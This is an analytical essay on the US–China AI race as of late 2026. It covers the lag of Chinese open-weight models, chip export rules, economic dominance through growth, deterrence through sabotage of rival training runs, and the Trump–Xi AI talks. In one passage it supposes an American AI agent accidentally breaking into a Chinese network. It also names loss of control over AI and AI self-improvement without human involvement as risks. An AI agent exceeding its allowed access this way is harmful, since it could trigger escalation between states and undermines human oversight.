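The best downloadable Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American models on sale to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for each downloadable model by counting the days since a public proprietary model first matched its score. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, and counting to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, gives 52.

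Other measures give a larger gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap for downloadable models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the test questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

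The ranking also changes quickly. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 at its October launch on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 had a clear lead on the index that Raschka uses, with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

China is therefore about as close as in *AI 2027*, or closer. In that scenario, DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, before it steals anything. The actual gap is also far smaller than the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. If AI research now goes twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a three-month lead is worth about six months of progress at the old pace, far less than the technological gap in the Gulf War.

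People disagree about how Chinese companies have stayed so close. American companies and security agencies accuse them of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot replied that the previous Kimi model improved mainly because of its new architecture, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The defences therefore didn't stop Chinese progress, but this doesn't show whether they worked or how much distillation had contributed before. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a company that kept its best AI to itself during a takeoff would prevent rivals from distilling it.

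### The models nobody outside can see

These comparisons all cover public models, but a takeoff would start with unreleased ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry some unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

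The real gap depends on how long each side holds its models back:

real gap = public gap + time the leader holds back − time the follower holds back

If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company does so for one month, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. If the Chinese company waits longer to release than the American one, the real gap is smaller than the public one. These delays are guesses, but they could easily matter more than the differences between benchmarks.

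A fast takeoff would make the public gap even less informative. A company whose AI was improving every week would have good reasons to use its chips for research rather than for customers. Its public models might then hardly improve, and a rival that judged its progress by them would think it was catching up.

### Compute, and the rule of November 2026

China is much further behind in chips than in models. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify in early 2025, and China about 15%. Their list covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, so the shares are rough, but China's is close to the 12% that *AI 2027* gives it in mid-2026.

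Measuring China's share of computing power by where chips are located leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Until recently, a Chinese laboratory could train models on Nvidia chips it couldn't import by renting them in a Malaysian data centre, for example. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

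The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access completely. Slower releases would leave it further behind the frontier on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3.1 Pro. If a company releases a model every six months and each one starts two months behind, the company is eight months behind just before its next release and five months behind on average. With a year between releases, those figures rise to 14 and eight months.

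That would help the United States in a takeoff that lasted several years. In a shorter one, the outcome would depend on how many chips each side had at the start. Over a longer period, the rule could also backfire by giving Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips, although they were already trying to replace American ones.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A lead might also bring dominance through ordinary economic growth, without the leading country using a new weapon, attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative.

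If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. The argument that a short lead would widen depends on a growth rate that keeps rising, as it might if AI and robots built more AI and robots in less and less time. Two countries could then follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's share of their combined output would still rise because it would reach each higher growth rate first.

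The table shows this for a country that would produce a quarter of the world's output, roughly the American share today, if every country were at the same stage. The rest of the world is six months behind it.

| Time for output to double | What the six-month lead multiplies the leader's relative size by | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 32% |
| 6 months | 2 | 40% |
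| 3 months | 4 | 57% |
| 1 month | 64 | 96% |
| 3 weeks | About 400 | 99% |

Davidson considers cases in which one nation ends up with more than 99% of global output. A nation with a six-month lead would need an economy that doubles about every three weeks to reach that share, and Forethought expects such growth only from tiny self-copying machines. If the economy grew at the rate of robot factories, which double yearly, the leader would have about a third of the world's output, a strong position but short of domination.

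The lead also has to last, but trade and the spread of technology would help other countries catch up. If they could copy the leader's methods within three weeks instead of six months, the leader would have only 40% even at the fastest pace in the table. A country could also gain an advantage from resources in space, because the first to reach them could claim far more energy and material than exists on Earth's surface.

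Forethought sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead. The LessWrong commenter, who thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world, explicitly assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong embargo. That is a strong assumption, because the countries being overtaken would see the leader go from a quarter of the world's output to more than half, and several of them have nuclear weapons. Wealth alone does not overcome a second-strike capability, as North Korea has shown. This kind of growth would give the leader a decisive advantage only if it eventually paid for effective defences.

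### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might act before the outcome of a takeoff was clear. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that any great power would stop a rival from gaining superintelligence first if it could, for fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of its AI, with harm to everyone.

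A rival can respond by spying on the project, then having hackers or insiders covertly sabotage its training runs. If that fails, it can openly attack the power supply or the computers, and finally bomb the data centres. Any country planning a bid for dominance knows this, so it should expect to fail and not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find.

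Like "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" supposes that AI doing AI research could fit a decade of progress into a year. To keep the situation stable, it recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities so that an attack on one wouldn't kill many civilians, and accepting some inspection.

A short lead makes sabotage more attractive because the saboteur has a smaller gap to close. A project slowed by 25% loses three months of progress in a year, and one slowed by 40% loses three months of progress in seven and a half months. Either slowdown would be enough to close the gap that Raschka measured, without destroying any buildings. The leader can sabotage its rival in the same way, and if both projects are slowed by 40%, the leader stays ahead and both progress more slowly.

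### Where the line is, and who can see it

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows what it has to deter, and a missile launch is unmistakable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a bid for superintelligence is much harder to recognise, since a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one serving customers. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Cold War rivals also lived with vague limits and made them clearer by talking. The limit that Hendrycks and Khoja care about most is on AI improving itself with no people involved.

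The events of 2026 make that line look blurred. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research while people still directed the work, and no single day marked a change from ordinary research to a takeoff. Even Anthropic relied on a forecast when it said it had met its own threshold. A foreign government would have to make a similar judgement with less information, then decide whether to attack on the basis of it.

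The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of a rival's AI project to deter it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, electricity and buildings are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence, because satellites can't detect a new algorithm. A government could also spread its research over many sites. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), written for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr add that destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy what the researchers know.

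Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies don't need satellites, because AI companies are poorly protected and hacking into employees' phones and messages would reveal a great deal. The most dangerous projects also need enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to move or hide. This is a good answer for the companies of 2025 and 2026, with their thousands of employees and vast buildings. It becomes weaker if takeoff is fast and AI does the research, for the reasons the LessWrong commenter gives, and weaker still if governments improve security, as almost everyone in this debate advises.

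Attacks can also drive projects into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. Burying a data centre takes years and would alarm the other side, so hiding matters mainly in a slow takeoff.

A fast takeoff may leave a rival too little time to react. Suppose a government needs two months to notice that a rival's research has accelerated, one to decide what to do and one to carry out an attack. The attack would come 7% of the way through a five-year takeoff and a third of the way through a one-year takeoff. In a ten-week takeoff, the short end of *AI 2027*'s range, it would come seven weeks after the rival reached superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly address this by setting the threshold for an attack at the automation of research rather than at superintelligence. That gives the government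 more time, but if research is automated only months before superintelligence arrives, a government that wants to be sure of stopping its rival has to act before the threshold is crossed.

### When attacking early makes sense

An attack to stop a rival from growing stronger is called preventive. A simple way to express the choice is that a government gains by attacking if

p × q × V > C

where p is the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, q is the chance that an attack would prevent it, V is how bad that outcome would be, and C is the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. Suppose V is 100, C is 20 and an attack has an even chance of working. Attacking then makes sense if p is above 40%. A government that expects AI to spread slowly might put p at 5% and do nothing. One that has been persuaded by *Situational Awareness* might put it at 60%.

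In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (RAND, 2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash argue that leaders are most tempted to attack preventively when they expect a rival's AGI to change the balance of power greatly, see little hope of living with the result, and think an attack would delay the AGI with acceptable consequences. They treat fast takeoff as one possibility among several, so they describe the conditions for an attack rather than forecast one.

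Governments usually hold back from attacking because of the consequences. Bombing American or Chinese data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. If C is more than half of V in the example, attacking doesn't make sense even when the leader is certain to win. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects data centres as well as cities, as long as both sides can still retaliate after a first strike. This makes the top steps of MAIM much less believable than the bottom ones. A missile strike is easy to trace, but a hacker who ruins a training run may never be identified.

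The closest precedent is the American response to China's first nuclear bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how American officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 and sounded out Moscow. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese weapons wouldn't change the military balance much. Washington could accept a rival's breakthrough because it expected a long delay between the first test and a fielded arsenal. An official who believed that the first bomb would disarm the United States within a year might have given different advice.

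### Racing as a trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions usually used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Their argument applies to any takeoff fast enough for the winner to use that advantage before others catch up. If Washington believes this, Beijing can believe it too, and would have a strong reason to attack before it lost the race. They also argue that racing leaves less time to make AI controllable, and that the winning government would hold so much power that democracy might not survive at home.

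"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the US and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so an agreement depends mainly on verification.

This argument holds if leaders think a race would probably end in war or in a loss of control. A president who rated both risks low and expected to win would still prefer to race, which is roughly the President's view in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. The argument is therefore more persuasive to people who accept all of its premises, including the danger of uncontrolled AI, than to those who accept only the premise about military advantage.

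Conjecture, a London AI company that campaigns against building superintelligence, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens. Their main case assumes a fast takeoff in which, once AI removes the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Without an international agreement, they expect the race to end in one of three ways: the leader dominates the world permanently, humanity loses control of the AI, or a country that has fallen behind starts a terrible war to avoid losing.

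In the Conjecture model, war is most likely when progress is predictable or easy to see, because the weaker side then knows that waiting will only make things worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors want visibility because they think a country won't dare to finish a project that its rivals can see. Both can be right, because visibility keeps the peace if the leader would back down when threatened. The Conjecture model assumes that the leader would keep going, in which case visibility brings the attack forward. It also assumes that a lead can only widen. The three years of open-weight releases since 2024 don't support that assumption, although AI was doing little of the research for most of that time.

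The faster and more decisive the leader's government says the takeoff will be, the more reason it gives the rival to act early, while the lead is small and the leader has no new weapons. This is a problem for any plan to win through a short, fast takeoff, including Aschenbrenner's. His plan requires the United States to build a lead large enough to disarm China and then offer China a deal, and Beijing would know about both stages throughout. The offer would be safest before the lead existed, but he thinks neither side could trust it then.

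### What Trump and Xi settled

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026. At the first meeting, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

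If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, or a training run failed at a tense moment, a quick explanation through the incident channel might stop the other side from treating it as the start of an attack. But the governments haven't said clearly what counts as an incident or what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government that had carried out sabotage would also use the channel to deny it.

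They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in such operations. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The understanding also covers only the use of weapons, not the research that leads to them, so a country could have a human approve every launch and still use weapons that a year of automated research had put decades ahead.

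The two leaders disagreed publicly about wider rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation of AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that chips also remained in dispute. The Commerce Department had announced new restrictions on the Monday before the meeting, and they took effect the day the presidents met. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the restrictions will test the détente. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories need to keep their lead and that the understanding on military AI has nothing to do with competition.

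The two governments have announced nothing that limits the share of AI research that AI may do, lets inspectors into data centres, or rules out sabotaging each other's projects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.
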